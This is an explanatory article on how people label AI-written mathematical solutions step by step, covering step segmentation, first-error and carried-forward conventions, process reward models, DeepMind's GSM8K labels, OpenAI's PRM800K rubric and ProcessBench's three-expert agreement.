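# Human step-by-step labelling of AI-written mathematical solutions: labellers, rubrics and agreement checks

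## What a step label is and why people supply it

A step label is a judgement on one part of a written mathematical solution. A language model writes the solution, and researchers divide it into steps that can be judged separately. A human labeller then reads the steps in order and records whether each one is correct. Researchers collect these labels because a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and because many mathematical tasks, especially proofs, don't end in an answer that anyone could look up. Between 2022 and 2026, several groups built datasets this way, covering material from grade-school word problems to doctoral qualifying exams.

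### How a model comes to write in steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. If the model has to answer at once, it cannot write out intermediate results and build on them. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a fairly small model solved 20.6% of school word problems when trained to write out its steps, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the final answer.

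Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make large models write out their steps, which they called a chain of thought. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt had no worked steps, but when the example included them, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

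Newer models write far more than this before they answer, and some closed models show users only a summary of it, as Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACES*. Labellers can only judge text they can see, which is usually the solution a model submits. A step label is therefore a judgement of that text. Wei and colleagues had already cautioned that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but that fully describing the computation behind the answer remained an open question.

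### What final-answer checking leaves out

The easy way to grade a solution is final-answer checking, which compares the last line with a known answer. This comparison now works very well. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. In August 2026 they gave the comparison to a language model, which agreed with the true verdict on 99.65% of earlier responses. The weakness of final-answer checking is that it ignores everything above the last line.

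Take an invented problem. A rectangular garden measures 6 metres by 4 metres. Fencing costs 5 dollars a metre, and delivery costs 30 dollars. What does it cost to fence the whole garden? A model writes:

1. One long side and one short side together measure 6 + 4 = 10 metres.
2. The fence goes round the whole garden, so it is 10 metres long.
3. At 5 dollars a metre, the fence costs 10 × 5 = 100 dollars.
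4. With delivery, the total is 100 + 30 = 130 dollars.

The solution reaches the right answer, 130 dollars, but two of its steps are wrong. Step 2 leaves out two sides of the garden, which halves the length, and step 3 contains a multiplication error that doubles the cost. The mistakes cancel, so the solution passes final-answer checking.

A solution can also reach the right number by a shortcut that contains no false statement. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids trying values until one fits, extrapolating a pattern from a few small cases, or proposing a plausible answer and only checking that it meets the conditions. Under the prompt, a derivation must show that the answer is necessary, not just consistent with the problem.

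How often a right answer comes from flawed reasoning depends heavily on the problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions with right answers to grade-school problems and found only two that had reached them by coincidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of Olympiad problems in which just 12.5% of the right answers from OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, came with fully correct reasoning. Those models are old now, but in the much larger ProcessBench dataset, too, right answers come with flawed reasoning more often on harder problems.

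Wrong reasoning is also hardest to catch when it leads to a right answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), who compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, point out that anyone with an answer key can filter out faulty solutions that end in a wrong answer, but not those that end in the right one. The faulty solutions that remain are harmful to a student who wants to learn the method.

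Checking the final answer cannot show whether a proof is correct. The statement to prove is known in advance, so every attempt ends at the same place, and what matters is whether each step follows from the ones before it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes proofs that read fluently but go wrong in a few unjustified claims on which the rest depends. Its own audit covers only eight proofs, so it is weak evidence of how common these faults are, but it gives a fair idea of what a labeller has to look for. The need for step-by-step checking has also grown because AI systems now write long proofs, including solutions to long-standing open problems. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, describe checking those proofs as an emerging bottleneck.

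### The decisions behind a label

The instruction "judge each step" leaves six things undecided, so two projects that decide them differently can label the same solution differently.

1. Where steps begin and end. The cut may follow the line breaks in the text, or someone (or another model) may divide the solution by its logic.
2. Who labels. A garden fence needs a careful reader; an Olympiad proof needs somebody with serious mathematical training. Researchers can test candidates on gold questions, items whose label they have already fixed. They also choose whether labellers see a reference solution, a known correct solution that helps with hard problems but may bias a reader towards one route.
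3. What the rubric asks. The rubric is the set of written rules by which labellers decide. A binary rubric allows only "correct" or "incorrect", while others leave room for a step that is valid but useless, or wrong but easily repaired. The rubric also has to cover the step that is true but comes without a reason.
4. Whether labelling stops at the first error or continues to the end.
5. How many people label each item. With several labellers, the project needs a consensus rule, which fixes how many must agree before a label counts, or a form of adjudication, in which discussion or a further reviewer settles the disagreement. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance.
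6. How step labels yield a solution-level score, a single verdict or number for the whole solution. Under the strictest rule, one incorrect step sinks the solution.

How a solution is divided into steps affects the rest of the labelling. Belkhiter and colleagues call the definition of a step "a non-trivial problem" and note that it varies with the model, the problem and the aim of the research. The mechanical approach is to follow the layout of the text. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), each block of text between line breaks counts as a step, and a response without line breaks counts as one step. Anyone can reproduce that rule, but models format their text differently. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found some solutions broken into short, logically incomplete fragments and others with several pieces of reasoning packed into one long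 paragraph.

The alternative is to divide a solution by content. *StepWiser* (2025) gives a language model rules for this: each chunk should serve one clear purpose and follow an unbroken line of thought, and a new chunk should start when the work enters a new phase, such as when the solver turns from finding a value to checking it. These chunks are easier to judge, but their boundaries depend on how someone interprets the text.

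Either way, the size of the steps affects the percentage that are correct. The garden solution has two incorrect steps out of four, but merging steps 2 and 3 would make that one out of three without changing the text. The percentage of correct steps is therefore a poor basis for comparing datasets unless their steps are similar in size.

### Steps after a mistake

Two careful labellers could disagree about a step that follows an error, even if neither has misread anything. Suppose a solution gives x = 2 where the right value is x = 3, and the next step reads "so x² + 1 = 5". This step follows from the line above, since 2² + 1 is 5, but it is false, since the true value is 10, and it brings the solution no closer to its goal. Zheng and colleagues use the same pair of values to explain why the correctness of later steps becomes "ambiguous or debatable".

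The labeller can stop at the first wrong step and give a first-error label, which is either the number of that step or a mark that no step is wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, argue that this takes people little more effort than judging the solution as a whole, because without an answer to look up, deciding whether a solution is correct already amounts to finding its first mistake.

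Another is to label every later step incorrect, on the ground that nothing built on a false value has been established. The third is error carried forward, familiar from school exams, where a marker gives credit to a step that follows validly from an earlier mistake. The garden solution comes out differently each time:

| Step | Stop at the first error | All later steps incorrect | Error carried forward |
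|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two sides measure 10 metres | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. The fence is 10 metres long | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| 3. 10 × 5 = 100 | no label | incorrect | incorrect |
| 4. 100 + 30 = 130 | no label | incorrect | correct |

Only error carried forward distinguishes the new mistake in step 3 from the sound addition in step 4. It is also the hardest for labellers, who have to remember the wrong values and judge each later step as if those values were right. Stopping early is quick and leaves less to disagree about, but it misses the multiplication error in step 3. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *AdvancedMathBench* that the earliest problem in a model's proof may be a trivial slip, with the flaw that invalidates the argument appearing later.

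A model that follows one of these conventions can't be scored fairly against labels that follow another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues told their models to mark every step after the first error as incorrect, then planned to test them on PRMBench, a benchmark that marks only the erroneous steps. The benchmark's usual score would have penalised every model for following instructions, so they compared only the position of the first error, which is the same in all three columns of the table.

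### Labels for training and labels for testing

A verifier is a model that judges solutions or steps. A process reward model is a verifier trained to score each step of a solution. Developers use it to pick the best of many candidate solutions, or to provide the reward when they train another model by trial and error.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) set out the usual definition in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. For each step t, the model reads the problem and the solution up to that step, and gives a probability pₜ that the step is correct. The probability that the first error falls at step j is then

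p₁ × p₂ × … × pⱼ₋₁ × (1 − pⱼ),

that is, every step before j is correct and step j is not. If a process reward model gave the four garden steps the probabilities 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, it would put the chance of a first error at step 2 at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the chance of no error at all at about 0.04. Training pushes up the probability of the position that the label names. Nothing after the first error enters the formula, which is why a first-error label is enough to train such a model.

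Gadetsky and colleagues note that some researchers instead use "process reward model" for a model that estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer. A wrong step can therefore score well if the solver tends to recover from it. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) see this as a serious weakness, since such a score does not establish that the step is correct in any absolute sense.

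Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels are better for training than final-answer labels because they show where a solution went wrong. A model told only that the answer was wrong has to infer where the error is. On hard problems, where most attempts contain an error somewhere, one more "wrong" teaches it little. The number of training labels matters a lot, and some mistaken labels may be tolerable if there are enough correct ones.

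Labels for testing a verifier serve as the answer key, so a verifier that correctly judges a wrongly labelled step loses a point. A few hundred solutions can be enough for a test set, but it makes sense to spend more on each one than in a training set, with better-qualified labellers and more checks. Test sets and training sets still have much in common, and builders of test sets have adopted methods first developed for training data.

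### Why people do the labelling

Anyone can read the model's text, but according to *The Critical Horizon* (2026), finding out whether each step is valid may require human experts or formal verification. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked hard for substitutes.

One substitute for human labelling uses the known final answer. A program has a model complete the solution many times from a given step, then labels the step according to how often those completions reach that answer. No person has to read the solution, but the method yields the forecast described above, and it cannot work on a proof, which has no final answer to reach. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic step labels can still be worse than labels from people or from language models acting as judges, although keeping only the labels on which different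 methods agree helps.

Formal checking is stricter because a plausible tone does not affect the result. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. They had a model write each proof sentence with a matching Lean step, then used Lean's result to label the sentence. The labels depend on how well the sentence and the Lean step match, and a step can fail because of its notation even when the mathematics is correct. The researchers had a second model audit a sample of the raw labels, and it found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs marked incorrect. They then filtered out the error types most prone to this, but in each of the two largest remaining types, the auditing model still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound.

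Language models can also judge solutions directly. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that such judges show systematic biases, including a preference for their own output. These biases may be acceptable in training data. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) began with proof scores from mathematical experts, but by the last two rounds of training an automatic process had entirely replaced human scoring. In the team's quality checks, the automatic labels matched expert judgement well.

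The case for human labels is stronger for testing. If one model supplies the labels used to test another, the test won't catch mistakes that both models miss. Even the Lean project relied on human labels for testing. On Hard2Verify, its verifier scored higher than one trained on human labels, but it scored lower on ProcessBench. People labelled the solutions in both benchmarks step by step.

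## The first large efforts: DeepMind's grade-school solutions and OpenAI's PRM800K

The first large collections of human step labels came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2022 and from OpenAI in 2023. Both groups wanted the labels mainly for training, to compare models rewarded for a right answer with models rewarded for right steps. The models whose solutions they labelled are long out of date, but builders of later test sets adopted much of the labelling procedure, and researchers still use OpenAI's data.

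### DeepMind's search for the first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues took their problems from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had released a year earlier. The model wrote each solution line by line. Each line counted as a step, and the last line gave the answer. A labeller saw the problem, GSM8K's reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one.

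The instructions defined a step as a major mistake if the information in it was incorrect, or if the solver could no longer reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". The first condition covers false statements and bad arithmetic. The second covers a step that may state nothing false but commits the solver to an approach that cannot work. In the garden problem, for instance, a model might write "I will find the cost of the fence by multiplying the area by 5 dollars". It may well calculate the area correctly, but it has to abandon this plan to reach the correct solution.

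DeepMind trained its process reward model on a label for every step, which the researchers derived from the single mark at the first major mistake. They labelled every step before the mark "correct" and the marked step and all later steps "incorrect", even if a later step's arithmetic was sound. This makes sense only because Uesato and colleagues defined each label as describing the whole solution up to that point.

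The conversion turns a labeller's single mark on each solution into several step labels. The final training set had 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels, or a little over six per solution. The labels up to the mark come from a person's judgement, while the rule assigns the later ones whether or not anyone read those steps.

Because its budget was limited, the team focused on problems that were hard for its model. It had the model solve each problem 96 times, took the most common answer, and kept the problem only if that answer was wrong. Labellers then received three solutions to each remaining problem. Some of these solutions were still correct.

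### Who labelled, and what the team threw away

Judging mathematical solutions takes special skill, so the researchers tested 91 candidates before using anyone's labels. The test consisted of four solutions for which three of the researchers had agreed on where the first major mistake was. Twenty-one candidates passed by getting at least three right.

Some labellers who passed the test still did poor work. The team had two people label 20% of the training problems and compared their labels. Four of the 21 labellers agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements and found that these four had typically made the errors. The team discarded everything the four had labelled, along with problems that labellers had flagged as ambiguous. This removed about 20% of the data and left 530 of the original 675 problems.

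This kind of cleaning removes unreliable labellers but doesn't catch individual mistakes, and most training solutions still had only one labeller. The team used a separate set of 162 solutions (913 steps) to check the reward models during training. More than one person labelled those solutions, and the authors settled the disagreements themselves.

The researchers had originally wanted labellers to correct the mistaken step as well, but dropped this because they could not explain the task precisely enough. Some corrections gave the result of a calculation before the calculation itself, which is awkward for a model that writes from left to right. Others stayed too close to the reference solution even though the model had taken a different, valid route. It was also harder to measure agreement between two people's corrections than between their first-error labels, which can be checked for an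 exact match.

### Reasoning errors behind right answers

People also labelled solutions to test the trained models. Uesato and colleagues defined the trace error rate as the share of problems with a right final answer for which the solution contains at least one incorrect step. For each of ten models they took 200 problems that the model had answered correctly, and had the solutions labelled twice. Four of the models show the pattern:

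| How the model learned | How the researchers chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Reasoning error behind a right answer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| By imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| By imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
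| By imitation, then from a reward model | Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |

The first two models got almost the same share of answers wrong, so checking only final answers would have rated them about equal. But the model trained only on final answers made reasoning errors far more often on the problems it got right.

The range in the last column comes from the choice of consensus rule. The lower figure counts an error only if both labellers found one, and the upper figure counts it if either did. The first model's upper figure is four times its lower one, but the model does worse than the second under either rule. The 3.4% in the last row is less reliable because its lower figure is zero, meaning that it comes entirely from solutions on which the labellers disagreed. The researchers compare this result with a 14.0% rate from earlier work and acknowledge considerable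 noise in all the trace error rates.

Labellers agreed less on these solutions than on the training solutions. On the doubly labelled training problems, they agreed on the position of the first error 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. These figures are slightly inflated because the team had used the same problems to remove the four labellers. On the right-answer solutions, labellers only had to say whether the whole solution was correct, and they agreed 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that mistakes are often clear-cut in solutions with wrong answers but can be more subtle in those with right answers.

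Some of the errors were plain nonsense. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and reached the right answer, 12.

Other cases were much less clear. The paper prints five randomly chosen solutions that labellers had marked as flawed despite their right answers. In one, the labeller had marked a blank line before the final answer, and the authors say they would have called the solution correct. In another, the marked step correctly gives the cost of 60 cookies at $0.10 each as $6. The only visible error is in the model's calculator note, where a number is rounded wrongly far down the decimals. The authors don't object to that label, but it's hard to see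 how it fits their definition of a major mistake. Five examples are too few to estimate how often this happened, but a few such labels make a real difference to a measured error rate of only 3 or 4%.

Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right agreed with the human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may hold only for problems where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

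### PRM800K and the move to harder problems

DeepMind's step labels had brought little improvement in final answers. When reward models chose among solutions from the same imitation-trained model, the error rate was 14.1% for a reward model trained with step labels and 14.8% for one trained without them. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that the amount of labelling mattered, and collected far more labels, on harder problems. The problems came from MATH, a dataset of 12,500 problems mostly at the level of high-school competitions. The team trained a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to put each step on a new line, then used it to write the solutions.

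Labellers now had to follow trigonometry and number theory. According to Lightman (2023), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, the company spent a long time working out whom to recruit. It eventually recruited doctoral students in mathematics and physics who wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's for slightly better pay.

OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. The dataset is named PRM800K after the roughly 800,000 labels used for training, which cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The training set excludes labels collected for quality control and labels from solutions that a labeller could not finish. Labellers could report a problem as broken, or give up if a solution was taking too long.

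In phase 1, the model proposed several alternatives for each step. The labeller rated each one, and the solution continued from a randomly selected good one. If every option was bad, the labeller could write their own step. With this steering, 85.1% of the phase 1 solutions ended correctly.

The method wasted a lot of labelling time. The alternatives were often repetitive, and because the next step could be any acceptable option, solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. OpenAI stopped using it after about 40,000 labels, about 5% of the final dataset.

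In phase 2, labellers received complete solutions and labelled the steps in order, stopping at the first bad one. Only 13.2% of these solutions ended correctly, but 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, because a faulty solution contributed the good steps before its first mistake and none of the steps after it.

Stopping there also made the comparison between the two kinds of training fairer. Both kinds of label then show whether a solution contains a mistake, and step-by-step labels add only the position of the first one. Labels on later steps would have given step-by-step training a further advantage.

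When the reward model trained on PRM800K chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the 500 test problems. Lightman reported 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of step labels. In smaller experiments, the team trained both kinds of model on identical solutions, and those trained on step labels still did clearly better. However, the large reward model supplied the labels in these experiments, because human labelling at that scale would have cost too much.

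### Selecting convincing wrong solutions

OpenAI divided phase 2 into ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote many solutions to every problem, and a program discarded most of those that reached the right answer. The current process reward model scored the rest, and labellers received the highest-scoring ones, which Lightman and colleagues call "convincing wrong-answer solutions". After each round, OpenAI retrained the reward model on all existing labels so that the next selection would target its remaining weaknesses.

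The team selected wrong-answer solutions that the reward model rated highly because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each, and a labeller could identify which. Labels on solutions with obvious errors would improve the model little. In a simulated test, again with a large reward model in place of people, the team estimated that one label on a solution selected this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The benefit of retraining between rounds is less certain. When the team tried repeated retraining in the same simulation, the process became unstable and the resulting reward models were no better.

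Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the solutions across both phases reach the correct final answer, so PRM800K contains few flawed solutions with correct answers, which had most concerned Uesato and colleagues. The selection probably also made the labellers' work easier. They could see the correct answer, so in most cases they knew before they began reading that the solution contained a mistake.

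### Great, okay and bad

DeepMind's labellers had to find one mistake, but OpenAI's had to place every step they read in one of three categories. These are positive, neutral and negative in the paper, and "great", "okay" and "bad" in the instructions that OpenAI released with the dataset. A fourth option, "unsure", was for cases the instructions didn't cover, and the team meant to review those and update the rules.

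A great step has to meet four conditions:

- Everything in it is correct.
- A reader can verify it in about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer if they are rusty in that area of mathematics.
- It fits the steps before it. It may also point out an earlier mistake that nobody had noticed.
- It is something a smart person might reasonably try.

The 30-second rule is the most unusual of these. A labeller could use a calculator for simple sums, or look up a theorem if a quick search would find it. If checking a step took pencil and paper, the labeller was to mark it bad even if it was true, because the model had not explained it well enough.

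Under the last condition, a sensible attempt can still be rated great if it leads nowhere, as long as the dead end is not obvious at once. OpenAI allowed this because it wanted the model to learn how to recover from such attempts. Under DeepMind's definition, the same step could be a major mistake if the solver had to undo it to reach the answer.

An okay step is correct and reasonable but adds nothing of substance. It may repeat the problem, offer encouragement or stall. The instructions illustrate stalling with a solver who wants the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and starts listing powers of two. The first few steps are great because they help reveal the pattern 2, 4, 8, 6. If the solver keeps listing powers without noticing the pattern, the steps become okay. Labellers could reasonably make that switch anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, and they did not have to be fully systematic about such borderline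 cases.

The bad category includes false statements, gibberish, irrelevant remarks, attempts that make no sense for the problem, reasoning in circles and references to diagrams that aren't there.

Omissions are awkward for step labels, because the missing part has no line of its own. The instructions deal with this through the equation x² + x = 0. A model writes:

1. The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0.
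2. If x is not 0, we can divide by x and get x + 1 = 0.
3. Answer: x = −1.

The labeller marks step 1 as great. Step 2 is correct because it states its condition, so it can also be marked great, or okay if the labeller thinks it causes confusion about the other case. The labeller marks step 3 as bad because the model treats its answer as complete there without having dealt with x = 0, which is also a solution.

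The same rule applies to proofs. Suppose the task is to prove that every solution of the equation is an integer. If the model checks only x = −1 and then writes that the proof is complete, the labeller rates the last line "bad", even though the theorem is true. If the model also writes that the remaining case, x = 0, is an integer, the labeller can rate every step "great".

### Two definitions of "neutral"

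Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two ways that don't match. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, while a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is "subtly misleading" or is a poor suggestion that is technically still valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution.

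The difference affects ordinary steps. A first line that only restates the problem is positive under the main text's definition, because it is correct and reasonable, but neutral under the appendix's, because it makes no progress. A subtly misleading step is neutral under the main text's definition but probably negative under the appendix's, where a neutral step must be "reasonable" and any step that falls short of neutral is negative.

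The labelling instructions are much closer to the appendix, and so is the example that OpenAI published with the data, in which a step that only restates the problem is labelled neutral. Anyone who uses PRM800K should therefore read neutral as "correct but not advancing the solution", not as "doubtful". When OpenAI scored whole solutions, counting neutral steps as positive rather than negative changed the share of problems solved by less than one percentage point. It chose to count them as positive, which also fits the appendix better.

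### A labelled solution from the dataset

The published example shows what a phase 2 label looks like in practice. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The model's solution has 16 steps, shortened here:

| Step | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aim is to find the largest integer that divides both numbers | okay |
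| 2 | One way is to factor both into primes and compare | okay |
| 3 | 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | bad |
| 4–14 | The prime factors of 20!, and how to find the common factor from them | none |
| 15–16 | The lowest shared powers are 2⁹ and 5⁴, so the answer is 320,000 | none |

The first equals sign in step 3 is wrong, because 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 32 × 10,000 = 320,000, not 200,000. The second equality, 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴, is correct. The correct factorisation of 200,000 is 2 × 10⁵ = 2⁶ × 5⁵.

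In steps 4 to 14 the model works only on 20!, and correctly. It finds, for example, that 20! contains 18 factors of 2 and four factors of 5. It then compares these with the wrong factorisation from step 3 and gets 2⁹ × 5⁴ = 320,000, which can't be right because it is larger than 200,000, one of the numbers it should divide. With the correct factorisation, the same method gives 2⁶ × 5⁴ = 40,000.

Labelling stopped at step 3, so the data contains no ratings for the eleven sound steps that followed or for the last two, which inherit the error. The labeller also rated four alternative versions of step 3 from the model. Three were rated okay, and the fourth repeated the false factorisation and was rated bad. The 16-step solution therefore produced seven labels in just over four and a half minutes.

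The example also shows a limit of the selection method. Although the solution comes from one of the last rounds, its reward-model score was only about 0.01, so it was not convincing at all. Choosing the highest-scoring wrong solutions does not help much when the available ones already score low.

### Gold questions

DeepMind had checked its labellers mostly against each other. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI checked theirs against OpenAI researchers, who went through some solutions and decided which steps a labeller could reasonably mark as bad. Before phase 2, every labeller had to answer 30 gold questions drawn from these solutions. Only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could take part, although a test that short measures a person's accuracy only roughly.

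OpenAI kept checking labellers after admitting them. In each of the ten rounds, it set aside another 10 to 20 problems as gold questions and mixed them at random into the ordinary work. It removed labellers whose work had declined too much in quality. It also used the results to find common mistakes and prepared teaching material about them.

Unlike an entry test, repeated checks can catch a labeller who becomes tired or careless. But the gold questions tested whether labellers marked the right steps as "bad", so they did little to check the choice between "great" and "okay", where the instructions left most to personal judgement. A labeller who agrees with the researchers may also do so because they share the same mistakes.

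### Why labellers saw the answer but no reference solution

OpenAI's labellers knew the correct final answer to each problem but had no reference solution, although MATH includes one for every problem. Lightman and colleagues worried that a reference solution would bias labellers towards one method. Competition problems can often be solved in several ways, and a labeller who has just read a neat algebraic solution may be too suspicious of a clumsy geometric one. DeepMind had already seen a form of this bias in corrections that stayed too close to the reference solution.

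The final answer carries less of this risk because it isn't tied to any one method. Labellers were given it to help them resolve misunderstandings. Without it, a labeller who misread a problem might mark a correct step as bad and never notice the mistake.

This policy assumes that labellers can follow an unfamiliar solution without a guide. Doctoral students can probably do that with high-school competition problems, but it becomes less likely as the mathematics gets harder. Lightman anticipated this problem in 2023, when he told an audience member who asked about proofs that people who can judge Olympiad-level solutions would be expensive and hard to find.

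### What later benchmarks kept

The first-error label lasted longest. Zheng and colleagues adopted it for ProcessBench in 2024, citing the OpenAI paper on how hard it is to judge anything after a mistake. Pandit and colleagues had people label every step in Hard2Verify, but one of the benchmark's three tasks is to find the first error. Even Kong and colleagues, who reject labelling that stops at the first error, record the position of the first fatal error in AdvancedMathBench.

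OpenAI's three categories did not catch on. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify have no label for a step that is correct but makes no progress. AdvancedMathBench separates errors that ruin a proof from errors that are easy to repair, but this does not measure how useful a correct step is. The idea behind the 30-second rule, that a true statement can fail for lack of explanation, did survive. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, and Hard2Verify gives no credit for a claim without adequate support.

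Later projects followed DeepMind in giving labellers reference solutions. ProcessBench's labellers had doctoral-level training, but they hesitated so much over the harder problems that the team gave them reference solutions after all. Hard2Verify's labellers had the official competition solutions from the start. ProcessBench also kept the entry tests and extended DeepMind's partial double labelling by requiring three people to agree on every solution.

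AdvancedMathBench also searched for convincing mistakes, but did so by running a verifier several times on each proof and keeping the plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. ProcessBench instead used equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so it included flawed solutions with right answers, which OpenAI's selection had mostly excluded.

PRM800K is still used, mainly as training data. Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on it that did better on ProcessBench than the publicly available ones they tested, which had learned from automatic labels. PRM800K is less suitable for testing whether a verifier can find errors, because its phase 2 test solutions stop at the first bad step and the end of the text therefore reveals where the error is. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions that could be used for such a test.

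Researchers also use the human labels to check automatic ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) measures the accuracy of its machine-made labels against PRM800K's test set, treating the human labels as judgements of whether each step is correct. But OpenAI's labellers also marked true steps as bad if checking them took pencil and paper, so an automatic method that accepts such a step is marked wrong even though the step is true.

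## ProcessBench: the first error, agreed by three experts

ProcessBench is a collection of 3,400 solutions for testing verifiers. Alibaba's Qwen team built it, and Zheng and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in December 2024. A verifier receives a problem and a solution, and has to name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. At least three human labellers had already done the same task for each solution, and the team discarded any solution on which no three of them agreed.

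### Collecting the solutions

ProcessBench takes its problems from the test sets of four existing datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (high-school competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both Olympiad-level problems). It contains 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 to problems from each of the other three datasets. Every problem has a final answer, so there are no pure proof problems.

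A single model wrote all the solutions in PRM800K. Zheng and colleagues used twelve models, from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, to get a wider range of styles and mistakes. All twelve contributed to the GSM8K part. A bug in the team's code left two out of the MATH part, and the team excluded four less accurate models from the two Olympiad-level parts.

The team also balanced the solutions by final answer, choosing 200 right and 200 wrong for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three. One of the Qwen models compared each final answer with the known one. The team tried to avoid taking too many solutions from either the weakest or the strongest models, since a verifier might otherwise do well by recognising a weak model's style.

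This worked only partly for the easy problems. Labellers found errors in 37 of the 41 GSM8K solutions by the smallest Qwen2 model, but in only two of the 23 by the largest Qwen2.5 model. In the Omni-MATH part, the share of faulty solutions is between 70% and 84% for every model, so style is a much weaker clue to whether a solution is faulty.

### Making the steps comparable

The models divided their solutions into steps very unevenly, which is a particular problem for first-error labels. Two labellers who notice the same mistake can give different step numbers if a line break splits one deduction in two, and labellers who object to different things can give the same number if a paragraph contains five deductions.

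Zheng and colleagues therefore removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, one of the models that had written solutions, insert new ones. It was supposed to make each paragraph a logically complete step without changing the wording. It altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team removed any solution whose final answer had changed. Other small changes could remain, but they would do little harm because labellers and verifiers read the same reformatted text.

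After this, solutions averaged about five steps in the GSM8K part and between seven and nine in the Olympiad-level parts. Many of the first errors were within the first four steps for GSM8K and MATH, and between steps 2 and 6 for the Olympiad-level problems.

### What counted as an error

The rubric named four typical kinds of error:

- Mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula.
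- Logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an assumption without support.
- Conceptual errors, where the solver misunderstands a mathematical idea or the problem itself.
- Completeness errors, where a condition, constraint or justification is missing and the gap affects the solution's validity.

The list was not meant to be complete, and the team encouraged labellers to rely on their own expertise. Labellers did not have to say which kind of error they had found, because Zheng and colleagues considered deliberate categorisation intractable. Their own example shows why. The problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model began like this:

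1. Cosine has a period of 360°, so adding or subtracting multiples of 360° does not change its value.
2. Since 568 − 360 = 208, cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is also symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, meaning that cos(−θ) = cos θ. Therefore cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This leads to n = 28, which is wrong. The label is step 3, recorded as 2 because the dataset counts steps from 0. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. For example, cos 30° is about 0.87 and cos 150° is about −0.87.

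Step 3 does start from a true premise, that the graph of cosine is symmetric about 180°. But reflecting an angle θ about 180° gives 360° − θ, not 180° − θ, so the model should have concluded that cos 208° = cos 152° and n = 152. One labeller might call this a misapplied formula, another an invalid deduction from a true premise, and a third a misunderstanding of symmetry. All three would still choose step 3, and the benchmark only requires them to agree on the step.

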